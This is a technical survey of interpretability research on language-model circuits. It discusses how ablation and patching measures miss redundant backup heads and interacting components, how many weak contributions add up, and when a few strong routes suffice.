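Ablating the circuit and the other 118 heads separately lowers the logit difference by a total of 6.19, but ablating them all together lowers it by only 3.68, a cross-interaction of about −2.52 before rounding. On 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, ablating all the heads did less damage than ablating only the circuit. The other 118 heads add 1.44 to the logit difference while the circuit is working, but once it is ablated they push towards the wrong name, and removing them raises the logit difference by 1.08.

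The circuit's share of the heads' combined effect therefore depends on whether the other heads are still present when we remove the circuit. If they are, removing it causes a loss of 4.75, or 129% of the 3.68 lost when we remove all the heads. If we remove the other heads first, removing the circuit causes a further loss of 2.24, or 61%.

Components can also back each other up, even in a circuit described as a chain. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied how GPT-2 small completes a range of years, and described its early MLPs as mostly feeding one another in sequence. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' test, ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the two separate drops combined. This suggests that their functions overlap, so measuring them separately understates how much they matter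 together.

### Can a different method find the missing parts?

Switching from NIE to PIE recovers the redundant heads but loses the dependent ones. Mueller instead recommends keeping a component if either test shows an effect. This would work fairly well for the IOI circuit. The top 26 heads by NIE include 19 of the circuit's 26, and the top 26 by PIE include 14, but together they include 23. The other three are the negative name movers and L11H2, which all have large negative effects, so ranking by absolute size would probably catch them. But the combined list also contains 12 to 19 heads that aren't in the circuit.

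Another option is to use a corrupted prompt closer to the clean one. If we only swap the two names in the IOI sentence, the interactions mostly disappear and the rankings nearly agree. But the repeated name is still in the same positions, so the outputs of the heads that detect the repetition change little. All four induction heads fall out of the top 26 by NIE, including L5H5, which ranks second when the names are unrelated. The rankings agree partly because both now miss these heads.

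Testing combinations of heads would reveal the interactions directly, but 144 heads have about 2.2 × 10^43 subsets. Testing only the 10,296 pairs is feasible, but it can miss larger groups. If three heads can each do a job alone, removing any two has no effect.

Gong and colleagues reduce the search by starting from heads that are already known. They measure each remaining head's ablation effect with the known heads in place and again with them removed, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This growth combines all the interactions between that head and the removed ones, so they don't have to measure each interaction separately. With the three name movers as the known heads, the method takes 284 runs per prompt.

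A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. Adding the top eight heads to a circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. Gong and colleagues counted all eight heads that Wang and colleagues labelled as backups, including those whose effects barely grew in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' test. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Gong and colleagues set heads to zero and measure the change in the whole output distribution, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues substitute corrupted values and compare only two names.

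The method worked less well outside this circuit. Across twelve tests on four groups of heads, its scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair each head did. It also needs a known set of heads to remove, so it can't find a redundant group unless researchers have already identified at least one of its members.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report interactions instead of trying to eliminate them. A large INT indicates that a head's effect depends on the prompt or on other components, so a ranking by single effects may be missing something. Its sign also helps distinguish redundant heads from dependent ones. In the IOI circuit, INT is negative for the name movers and positive for the heads that supply them with information.

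But INT doesn't show which other components are involved. Ablating the name movers hardly changes the effect of L10H10, which has an INT of −0.37, but it increases the effect of L10H2, which has an INT of only −0.07, by 0.26. Vaidyanathan and colleagues relied on Wang and colleagues' earlier work on what the heads do to interpret the values, and acknowledge that other models may not divide into such distinct groups.

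A part can also matter when its INT is zero. Suppose the output is 1 when B and at least one of M and C are active, and 0 otherwise. All three are active on the clean input and inactive on the corrupted one. Corrupting M in the clean run changes nothing because C is still active, and restoring M in the corrupted run changes nothing because B is inactive. M's NIE, PIE and INT are therefore all zero, and so are C's, but corrupting M and C together changes the output from 1 to 0.

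## Do many small contributions add up to the output?

Measuring parts one at a time can't show how much the weak ones matter together. Researchers have to remove many of them at once or add up their contributions. An early study of this kind looked at image classifiers whose layers, like a transformer's, add their outputs to a running sum.

### Residual networks as collections of paths

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) point out that data can go through or skip each block of a residual network, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths. Their main network had 54 blocks (110 layers) and therefore about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ paths.

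Researchers trained a residual network to classify small photographs, then deleted one block at a time, leaving its skip connection in place. Each deletion removed half of the paths, yet for most blocks the error rate did not noticeably change. Deleting a block that reduces the image's resolution raised the error a little more. Deleting any layer of VGG, an older design without skip connections, left the network no better than random guessing.

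When Veit and colleagues deleted several random blocks from a residual network at once, its error rate rose gradually with the number deleted. The network misclassified about 6% of images when intact, around 20% after ten deletions and far more after twenty. They compare the network to an ensemble, a group of models that predict jointly, because an ensemble also loses accuracy gradually as models are removed.

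Veit and colleagues then measured how much of the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights, came through paths of each length. The gradient along a single path shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on it. More than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 blocks, but nearly all of the gradient came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. To check that the longer paths were unnecessary, they trained a new network using only a random 23 of its 54 blocks at a time, which made most paths about as short as these. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, which is not a significant difference.

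These short paths may also explain why the network still works after blocks are deleted. Deleting d of n blocks leaves a fraction C(n−d, x)/C(n, x) of the paths that go through x blocks. After ten deletions, 34% of the paths through 5 blocks remain, compared with 1.5% of those through 17 and 0.04% of those through 27, the average length.

The gradient therefore comes mostly from a small share of the paths, but 0.45% of 1.8 × 10^16 paths is still about 80 trillion. The gradient also shows which paths affect training, not how much each contributes to a particular output.

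Two follow-up papers support parts of this picture. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) describes a 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block. Its error rate on the same photographs was 6.42%, compared with 6.37% for a 110-layer network with as many parameters. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) also treats these networks as ensembles, but argues that the ensemble is dynamic and that this makes very deep networks easy to train without losing the advantage of depth.

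### Useful, redundant and harmful contributions

If deleting a part barely changes the output, the part may be making a small useful contribution, duplicating other parts, making the output slightly worse, or doing nothing. Deleting the whole group of similar parts helps tell these cases apart.

| Kind of part | Effect of deleting it alone | Effect of deleting the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Weak and useful | Slightly worse | Much worse |
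| Weak and redundant | Little or no change | Much worse |
| Weak and harmful | Slightly better | Better |
| Idle | No change | No change |

The image classifier's blocks seem at least partly redundant. Deleting a single block usually had no noticeable effect, but deleting ten together raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points.

### How much of a language model reproduces its output?

In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) asked how small a subgraph of a language model can reproduce its predictions on ordinary text. They studied ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral, on up to 5,000 short Wikipedia passages.

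Their graph has separate edges for every token position. An attention edge carries what one head copies from one position to another, an MLP edge carries the output of a whole MLP layer at one position, and a residual edge carries the stream forward unchanged. For a text of 100 tokens, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 5,022,103 edges. The method, called s-Trace, builds a subgraph of a chosen size s:

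1. Run the model once and score each edge by the size of the vector it carries (the sum of the absolute values of its entries), as a share of the total for all edges into the same node.
2. Start at the model's final state for the last token and add the highest-scoring edge that leads into it.
3. Make the edges into the newly reached node available, add the highest-scoring edge available anywhere, and repeat until the subgraph has s edges.
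4. Run the model again with every other edge set to zero.

Kervadec and colleagues compare the two sets of predictions by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities:

TV = ½ Σ |P(v) − P′(v)|

Here P(v) is the full model's probability for token v and P′(v) is the subgraph's. If the full model gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and the subgraph gives them 70%, 20% and 10%, the total variation is 0.1. It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions that don't overlap. Unlike a logit difference, it covers every token in the vocabulary.

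Subgraphs with fewer than 0.01% of the edges reproduced the model's predictions poorly. The error fell steeply as the share of edges rose from there to about 1%. A subgraph with about 0.1% of the edges recovered the most likely next token, and one with about 1% recovered 40% to 60% of the probability mass. Recovering more than 60% took roughly ten times as many edges.

Once the subgraph had recovered the first 10% of the mass, each equal increase in the recovered mass multiplied the number of edges by about the same factor. Kervadec and colleagues interpret this as many relatively independent paths adding up to the rest of the distribution. The curve is consistent with that interpretation but doesn't test whether the paths are independent. Testing that would require checking whether two groups of edges together improve the predictions by as much as the sum of their separate improvements.

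The figure of 0.1% also makes the computation look sparser than it is, because over 99% of the edges are attention edges. In Qwen3-14B, a subgraph of this size was about half attention edges, 30% residual edges and 20% MLP edges. If the same proportions held in the graph with 5,022,103 edges, the subgraph would keep about 2,500 of the five million attention edges but about 1,000 of the 3,101 MLP edges, or about a third.

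Most of the edges in these small subgraphs were in the earlier layers, while larger subgraphs drew more on later layers and attention. Subgraphs for different texts shared many components. They had to be larger when the model was less certain or when its top prediction was a rarer word, though the average correlation with uncertainty was only 0.22.

### What a greedy search can show

If a subgraph with 1% of the edges recovers half of the probability mass, a much smaller one might also do so. Finding the best subgraph of each size would take far too long, so Kervadec and colleagues describe their result as an upper bound on the number of edges needed.

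A greedy search like this one can miss better subgraphs because it chooses edges by size, not by their effect on the output, and never removes an edge it has added. Suppose three edges lead into a node and carry +5, −5 and +1. The search adds the first two, which cancel out, before it adds the +1 edge, which determines the result. It also can't consider an edge until it has reached the node the edge leads into, so it may overlook an important edge behind an apparently minor one.

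The results therefore show only that this search needed far larger subgraphs to recover the rest of the distribution. A better search might find smaller ones, as Wu and Barez's sampling method did for a Llama model. Kervadec and colleagues suggest 0.1% as a rule of thumb for the smallest faithful circuit, but acknowledge that better methods might lower that figure.

Setting edges to zero can also put the model into states that never occur normally. A small subgraph may then fail because of the zeros rather than because the missing edges carried information it needed. When Kervadec and colleagues tried a less disruptive way of removing attention edges, the results were consistent with their main ones.

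The reverse test removed only the subgraph's attention and MLP edges. The predictions changed little when the subgraph had less than 0.01% of the edges, but changed greatly when it was larger. The selected edges therefore matter as a group, though some may be unnecessary.

The study shows that the edges added late in the search together improve the reconstruction. It doesn't test these edges individually, so it can't separate useful ones from redundant ones. It can't identify harmful edges either, because the target is the model's own output, and an edge that makes the model's predictions worse still helps to reproduce them.

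### When no single path gives the right answer

To identify harmful contributions, researchers have to compare the model's predictions with the token that actually comes next. Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic did this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), using a model small enough to study weight by weight. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters on English text and code.

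Given "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicts "E", completing the name of a neurotransmitter. Each logit is the sum of the scores from three paths: one directly from the current token, "IN", and its position, one through attention, and one through the MLP. No path ranks "E" first. The direct path scores "Mrs" highest, the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION". But "E" scores fairly well on all three, so it has the highest total.

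For example, suppose that three paths each give the correct answer, "E", a score of 3. Each path also gives 5 to one of three wrong answers, a different one for each path, and 1 to the other two. "E" then has the highest total, with 9 against 7 for each wrong answer. Every path on its own would give a wrong answer, so no single path can explain the prediction.

### Large weights that do nothing or do harm

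Turner and colleagues then divided the paths into virtual weights. A virtual weight is the strength of the direct connection between two units through the residual stream, calculated by multiplying the matrices between them. For instance, multiplying the matrix that turns tokens into vectors by the matrix that turns vectors into logits gives a weight from every token to every possible next token.

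The vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so there are 16.8 million of these direct weights, but the two matrices contain only 2.1 million numbers. Training therefore can't adjust one weight without changing others. Turner and colleagues call a resulting weight an "interference weight" if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

To include the MLP, they replaced it with a transcoder of 4,096 features and an error term for what the features miss. The whole model then has 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times as many as its original parameters. They measured two properties of these weights:

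- **Effectiveness** is how much the weight changes the model's predicted probabilities, averaged over about 537 million tokens of text.
- **Helpfulness** is how much the loss rises on average when they remove the weight. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. A negative value means that the model does better without the weight.

For a weight w that leads to the logit of token j, the effectiveness is

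½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)]

where s is the activity of the weight's source, p_j is the predicted probability of token j, and E is the average over the text. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if its target is never plausible. If the sources are equally active, a weight to a token with a probability of 0.01% has to be 50 times as large as a weight to a token with a probability of 50% to be equally effective.

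The largest direct weight from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths lower the score of "utions" so much that this weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Its small effect is harmful because it always raises the probability of a wrong token. When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness rather than size, "utions" dropped out of the top ranks and "E" rose to second, behind "T".

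Large weights can also cancel. One feature is active mainly on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Position also affects this feature through attention, by a nearly equal and opposite amount, so together the two effects add a roughly constant amount. Someone who looked only at the largest weights would wrongly conclude that the feature detects position. In other cases the largest weights are informative. For example, a feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to Chinese punctuation and pieces of Chinese characters.

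### How many of the weights help?

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats (units of the natural logarithm).

The last column of the table expresses the extra loss as a fall in the geometric mean probability of the correct token.

| Weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) | Fall in probability |
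|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 70% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 85% | 0.07 | 7% |

Many of the weights therefore contribute little or nothing. But removing 99% of the weights, which leaves about as many as the original model has parameters, made the predictions significantly worse.

Helpfulness takes much longer to measure, so Turner and colleagues estimated it for a random sample of 7,765 weights. Of these, 47.6% were helpful on average, about 13% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful. Many of the average effects were too close to zero to tell whether the weight helped or harmed, but the clearly helpful weights alone made up tens of percent of the sample.

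The helpful effect is much more concentrated than these counts suggest. The most helpful 2.43% of the weights, about 8 million across the whole model, would account for 90% of the summed helpfulness, and the top 13.6%, about 45 million, would account for 99%. The small share that supplies most of the benefit still contains more weights than the original model has parameters. These figures come from removing one weight at a time, and Turner and colleagues expect removing many together to have further effects.

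Harmful weights were nearly as common as helpful ones, but the helpful effects in the sample added up to about 13 times the harmful ones. In a separate sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful.

This is the only study discussed here that directly demonstrates weak and harmful contributions. It also shows that many weak contributions are useful, although their number depends on the units chosen, and the same model might look sparser in other units. The results come from a one-layer model whose loss was still falling when training ended, so the balance between helpful and harmful contributions may differ in larger or more fully trained models.

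### Combining evidence to recall a fact

Larger models can also reach an answer by adding up contributions that are each insufficient alone. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (*Summing Up the Facts*, 2024) studied how Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They multiplied each component's output by the model's final matrix to see which tokens it raised directly, and split each attention head's contribution by the words it came from.

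They found four mechanisms that all raise the score of "Italy". Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of associated words such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads attend to "country" and raise the scores of many country names, whatever the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the MLPs mostly raise the scores of the same broad set of countries.

An invented example with two of these mechanisms shows why both are needed:

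| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Without the relation heads, "Italy" ties with "Rome", and without the subject heads it ties with "Spain". Measuring only the logit difference between "Italy" and "Spain" would hide the relation heads' contribution, because they raise both equally. Chughtai and colleagues make the same point about the IOI task, where the logit difference doesn't show why the model predicts a name at all.

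Under one definition, a computation is additive if several components each directly raise the right answer's score, their outputs differ in kind, and their sum favours the right answer even where individual components don't. For example, a network could identify multiples of 6 by starting a score at -1.5 and adding 1 if the number is divisible by 2 and 1 if it is divisible by 3. Only multiples of 6 get a positive score. The two divisibility checks don't interact in their effect on the score, but they form an AND gate if we measure only whether the score is positive. Whether contributions seem to add up or depend on each other can therefore change with the output we measure.

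This is evidence of useful contributions that are each insufficient alone, but not of thousands of tiny ones, since a handful of heads account for much of the effect for each type of fact. The prompts were a small handwritten set on which the model already ranked the right answer in its top ten. The method also measures only direct effects on the logits, so it leaves out how earlier layers supply the heads with information.

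### Arithmetic by many rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a similar process spread over many more components. They studied how Llama3-8B and three other models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. When they set everything outside this circuit to its average, the circuit's faithfulness was 0.96.

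Nikankin and colleagues then looked at individual neurons and found that about 200 in each of 16 layers were enough for each arithmetic operation. That is only about 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, but still about 3,200 neurons. Many of them respond to a simple pattern, which the researchers call a heuristic. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. The researchers could match 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one type of heuristic.

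Several imprecise rules can together identify an exact answer. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the score of every number from 150 to 180, another adds 1 to numbers ending in 8, and a third adds 1 to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The right answer, 158, scores 3, and no other number scores more than 2.

To test whether the model relies on these neurons, Nikankin and colleagues removed all those belonging to one type of heuristic. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% on the problems that heuristic applies to, and by less on other problems. They say it didn't fall further because some neurons don't respond to every problem they should, and because other heuristics still support the right answer. The contributions are therefore useful and partly redundant. Removing neurons from several of the heuristics that apply to a particular problem lowered accuracy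 much more than removing the same number from heuristics that don't apply.

The model's mistakes also suggest that the total contribution matters more than the number of neurons. Problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than problems it got right, but those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the correct answer.

Nikankin and colleagues defined the heuristics by looking for patterns that people can recognise, so they may have missed others. The four models date from 2021 to 2024 and treat numbers such as 226 as single tokens. Models that split numbers into single digits might work differently.

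### More than one way to retrieve a fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found redundancy at an earlier stage of factual recall, where the model builds up information about the subject. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

They first looked for the earliest layer at which the model had processed the name enough. To do this, they copied the name's representation from one layer into all later layers and checked whether the model still answered "German". They then searched for a short sequence of layers that could produce this representation. At each step they skipped as many layers as possible, giving the skipped layers values from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. They counted a sequence as sufficient if the model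 still gave the original answer.

In a second search, they let the sequence end at any layer. If this produced a different sequence, they counted it as an alternative.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of first sequence | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Average last layer of first sequence | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Prompts with an alternative | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of alternative | 9.5 | 10.5 |
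| Average last layer of alternative | 13.9 | 18.1 |

The lengths include the initial embedding. For about a third of the prompts, Hochman and colleagues could also join the start of the first sequence to the end of the alternative and get another sequence that worked.

Retrieval therefore combines the AND and OR gates described earlier. Several layers in a sequence usually have to work together, but another sequence can often replace that one. Two sequences count as different even if they share some layers. Each sequence consists of whole layers, so it contains many paths through individual heads and MLPs.

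Hochman and colleagues consider their results a lower bound on redundancy, because a greedy search can miss sequences that work. But they are unsure whether the model uses the alternatives in ordinary runs or whether the alternatives are left over from training. The average last layer of the alternatives also depends on what the skipped layers receive. It moved from 13.9 to 17.7 in LLaMA and from 18.1 to 20.9 in Qwen when those layers received a copy of the name's earlier representation instead of values from another prompt. The experiments show that the models can retrieve a fact in more than one way, but not how much each way contributes to a normal answer.

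## When do a few strong routes suffice?

The best evidence that a few strong routes can suffice comes from subject-verb agreement. An English verb has to match its subject in number, so a model completing "The key to the cabinet" should prefer "is" to "are". The model only has to move one piece of information, singular or plural, from the subject to the verb, so a single route could in principle be enough.

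### One path in older networks

In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) looked for such a route in a two-layer LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and updates an internal memory. They defined the output as the score of the right verb form minus the score of the wrong one. They then moved the subject's vector from the midpoint between its singular and plural forms to its actual value, and used the chain rule to divide the resulting change in the output among all the paths.

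The same path was largest in every type of sentence. It carries the subject's number to the second layer's memory, keeps it there while the network processes the intervening words, and then passes it to the output.

| Words between subject and verb | Paths | Largest path's share, singular subject | Largest path's share, plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 47% | 33% |
| Prepositional phrase | 6,946 | 10% | 5% |
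| Prepositional phrase and adverb | 41,561 | 7% | 3% |

These shares count only positive contributions. An equal division among 41,561 paths would give each 0.002%, so 3% is a very large share for a single path, but the other paths still supply 97%. Lu and colleagues call the other paths' overall contribution insignificant by comparison, but these figures don't support that.

Their ablation test also suggests that the path plays a more modest role. On sentences with a prepositional phrase, keeping only this path and fixing everything else at its average lowered accuracy from 87% to 70%. Guessing would give 50%, so the path alone preserves about half of the accuracy above chance. Removing the path lowered accuracy to 51%, but this also fixed parts of the network that many other paths use. Lu and colleagues expected the path's share to shrink further in longer sentences.

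A transformer has too many paths to list. In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) therefore used a greedy search to find influential paths through BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. For each input word, they chose the most influential position in each layer, then the most influential attention head or skip connection between those positions. On grammar tasks, the resulting path carried 14% to 21% of a word's positive influence, although BERT has at least 10^11 paths.

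A further test kept only the paths from words that favoured the right answer and set everything else to zero. Accuracy on four agreement tasks fell from 96–100% to 56–70%. On a task about the gender of pronouns, it rose from 73% to 89%. The test removes misleading words as well as weak paths, so a high score doesn't show that the weak paths were unimportant.

### A few hundred neurons

Results for larger models look much more concentrated. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons. They used four sentence templates, with 300 sentence pairs per template to find a circuit and another 40 to test it. They ranked the neurons at each token position, kept the highest-scoring ones and set the rest to their average values.

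About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. The circuits were also nearly complete, meaning that ablating only these neurons did almost as much damage as ablating every neuron. But the circuits include no attention heads, and the model's heads kept operating throughout, so the result doesn't show how many attention routes carry the subject's grammatical number.

Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces each nonlinear step with a linear approximation for the current input and multiplies each neuron's change by its gradient. Llama's MLPs multiply two signals computed from the same input, and this procedure would count their product twice. RelP therefore halves the gradient, which assigns half of their joint effect to each signal. The scores then add up, but they don't show how much the two signals depend on each other.

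A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. Arora and colleagues ranked the edges between the top 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 edges, or about 100 per neuron, to exceed 80% faithfulness. A circuit this densely connected can contain an enormous number of paths.

### One computation in two sets of units

The same computation can also yield circuits of very different sizes, depending on which units researchers count. When Arora and colleagues ranked units with integrated gradients, an older method, circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of the same MLPs' outputs.

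Rotating the axes used to describe a vector can make one large contribution look like many small ones. Suppose a layer writes the vector (2, 0, 0, 0), and a later step multiplies it by the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and adds up the results. The answer is 2, all of it from the first number. In rotated axes, the same vector can become (1, 1, 1, 1) and the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The answer is still 2, but each of the four numbers now supplies 0.5. With 1,024 numbers, a rotation could spread the same signal so that each number supplied less than 0.1% of it.

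Later layers read MLP outputs through matrices, which can absorb a rotation of those outputs without changing the network's behaviour. The individual numbers in an MLP output therefore have no special status, whereas neurons do because each one goes through a nonlinear function separately. For example, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees first, the same vector becomes (0, −1.41), which the function turns into (0, 0).

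Researchers call a set of units with this status a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is why circuits of neurons are so much smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. They also found that circuits of neurons could be about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features, which a separate network learns so that only a few are active at once. A large circuit in MLP outputs is therefore weak evidence that the computation has many independent parts.

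### Eighteen neurons and one attention head

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) identifies an even smaller circuit in Pythia-1B, which has 131,072 MLP neurons and 128 attention heads. Ten neurons at the subject's position respond strongly to plural subjects. One head in layer 13 carries this information to the last position, where eight neurons in the final two layers adjust the verbs' scores. Some of these eight favour the verb form that agrees with the subject, and others oppose it.

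Yao and colleagues measured G, the log-probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. They calculated two scores for the circuit:

- Necessity = (G − G_average) / G
- Sufficiency = (G − G_swapped) / (G − G_other)

G_average is the value of G when the circuit's activations take their average values. G_swapped is the value when they come from a sentence whose subject has the opposite grammatical number, and G_other is the value when the whole network runs on that other sentence. On 192 pairs like "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", G was 3.48, G_average was 0.76, G_swapped was −2.29 and G_other was −3.48. The circuit's necessity was therefore 78% and its sufficiency 83%.

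| Components | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The attention head alone | 67% | 68% |
| The head and 18 neurons | 78% | 83% |
| The head and all 114,688 neurons in the chosen layers and positions | 83% | 88% |

The 18 neurons capture nearly all of the effect available in those layers and positions, although the head alone accounts for most of it. Information about number also travels by other routes, through a second head and some neurons at the preposition. Yao and colleagues left out the first MLP layer because ablating it at the subject's position severely damaged the model.

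Their "sufficiency" also differs from the earlier meaning, because they don't ablate the rest of the network. It is the circuit's joint NIE as a share of the total effect, or its joint PIE if we call the other sentence clean. The two sentences' average scores are exact opposites, as they would be if every pair appeared in both directions. If so, the average NIE and PIE are equal by design, and this sufficiency measure can't reveal an interaction between the circuit and the rest of the network.

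Yao and colleagues say that building the circuit involved several judgement calls. They used RelP to find candidates, added a few neurons by hand with the help of another method, and then removed three of the resulting 21. They don't claim that the circuit is complete, or the smallest or best possible.

The circuit also worked on sentences that weren't used to find it. On three other templates, its necessity was 67% to 86% and its sufficiency 78% to 89%. On 80 natural sentences from Wikipedia, its necessity was 73% and its sufficiency 82%. It failed on templates with an added adverb, so it doesn't cover every form of agreement.

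The attention head is a practical example of the rotation problem. Its output has 256 numbers, but Yao and colleagues trained a search that found a single direction with about 71% necessity and 71% sufficiency. The other 255 directions together had a slight opposite effect. In the head's original coordinates, this signal could look like small contributions from many numbers.

The number of important neurons also changed during training. Pythia-1B learned agreement within the first 2,000 of 143,000 steps, using a more diffuse set of neurons and two different heads. At the subject's position, reaching at least 50% on both measures took about 42 of the top-ranked neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Circuits in ten smaller Pythia models generally shrank too, although two grew again after sudden rises in the training loss. A model can therefore do the same task equally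 well with many neurons or with few.

### The path of least resistance

Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, study which words in a prompt influence the answer. Their method, Resistance-based Information Flow in Transformers, treats the model as an electrical network. Each token at each layer is a node, and an edge from token j to token i in the next layer has the conductance

c(i, j) = ½(A_ij + δ_ij)

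Here A_ij is how much token i attends to token j, averaged over all the heads in the layer. The term δ_ij is 1 if i and j are the same position and 0 otherwise, which represents the residual stream. An edge's resistance is 1/c, and a path's resistance is the sum of the resistances of its edges. The score of a token s is

RIFT(s) = 1 / min_P Σ 1/c

where the minimum is over all paths P from the token to the final position. For the token that holds the answer, the best path in 94% to 100% of prompts stays at that token's position for some layers, jumps once to the final position and stays there. Staying in place adds between 1 and 2 per layer, while the jump adds 2/A. An attention weight of 0.5 adds only 4, but a weight of 0.01 adds 200, so one weak link can dominate the score.

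Jin and colleagues tested the RIFT scores on 576 new prompts and four models with up to 4 billion parameters. The prompts included lists of records such as "river: M" and questions about Wikipedia passages. They replaced 12 tokens in each prompt, one at a time, using two random replacements for each, and measured how much the answer's score changed. The average rank correlation between this change and the RIFT score ranged from 0.52 to 0.68 across nine sets of prompts. For comparison, the effects of two different replacements for the same token had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.71.

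Attention rollout and attention flow, two older scores that combine many paths, had correlations of at most 0.37. Jin and colleagues explain this by counting the paths. At each layer, a path can stay in place or move forward, so with L layers there are C(t − s + L − 1, L − 1) paths from position s to the final position t. In a model with 28 layers, a token one position before the final one has 28 paths, while a token 100 positions before it has about 3 × 10^27.

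They then prove what happens if every edge has the same conductance c:

- Every path has L edges and a resistance of L/c. RIFT therefore gives every token the same score, c/L.
- Rollout multiplies the conductances along each path and adds up the products. Each product is c^L, so the score is c^L times the number of paths, which strongly favours early tokens.
- Attention flow measures how much can pass from the token to the final position without exceeding any edge's conductance. The token has t − s + 1 useful outgoing edges, and each can start a route that shares no edge with the others. The score is therefore c(t − s + 1), which also favours early tokens.

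Real attention weights aren't equal, but the bias is still large. In the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts.

This shows that these ways of combining paths work badly, but not that weak paths are negligible. All the conductances are positive, so the graph can't represent contributions that cancel. It also leaves out what the heads copy and how the MLPs transform it. Each edge combines several routes, because the attention weights are averaged over heads.

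RIFT also predicts a ranking of tokens, not how much of each token's effect goes through its best path. If every token's best path carried a tenth of its effect, ranking the tokens by their best paths would give a perfect correlation, even though 90% of the effect went through other paths. The correlations were also lower, at 0.29 to 0.47, when Jin and colleagues predicted whether a replacement raised or lowered the answer's score as well as the size of the change. They hypothesize that content travels through a few strong routes.

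### Training a network to have few connections

Another approach is to build networks in which each neuron has only a few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training transformers with most of their weights forced to zero. They then pruned each model to find the smallest circuit that could do a simple task. More accurate circuits needed more edges, but the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss. Ablating them severely impaired performance on the task.

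These results show that a language model can do some tasks through a few readable connections, but they don't show that ordinary models do. Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser reduces a model's capability. They also consider the method unlikely ever to produce frontier models directly, because sparse models are so expensive to train. They propose linking a sparse model to an existing dense one with linear maps called "bridges".

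A researcher who replicated the work on three small tasks also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits, but argued that pruning can produce a circuit that works differently from the original model. In one test, pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes.

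In another test, the circuit had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The prompts used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the pruned circuits failed when both names had the same gender, although the original model usually succeeded.

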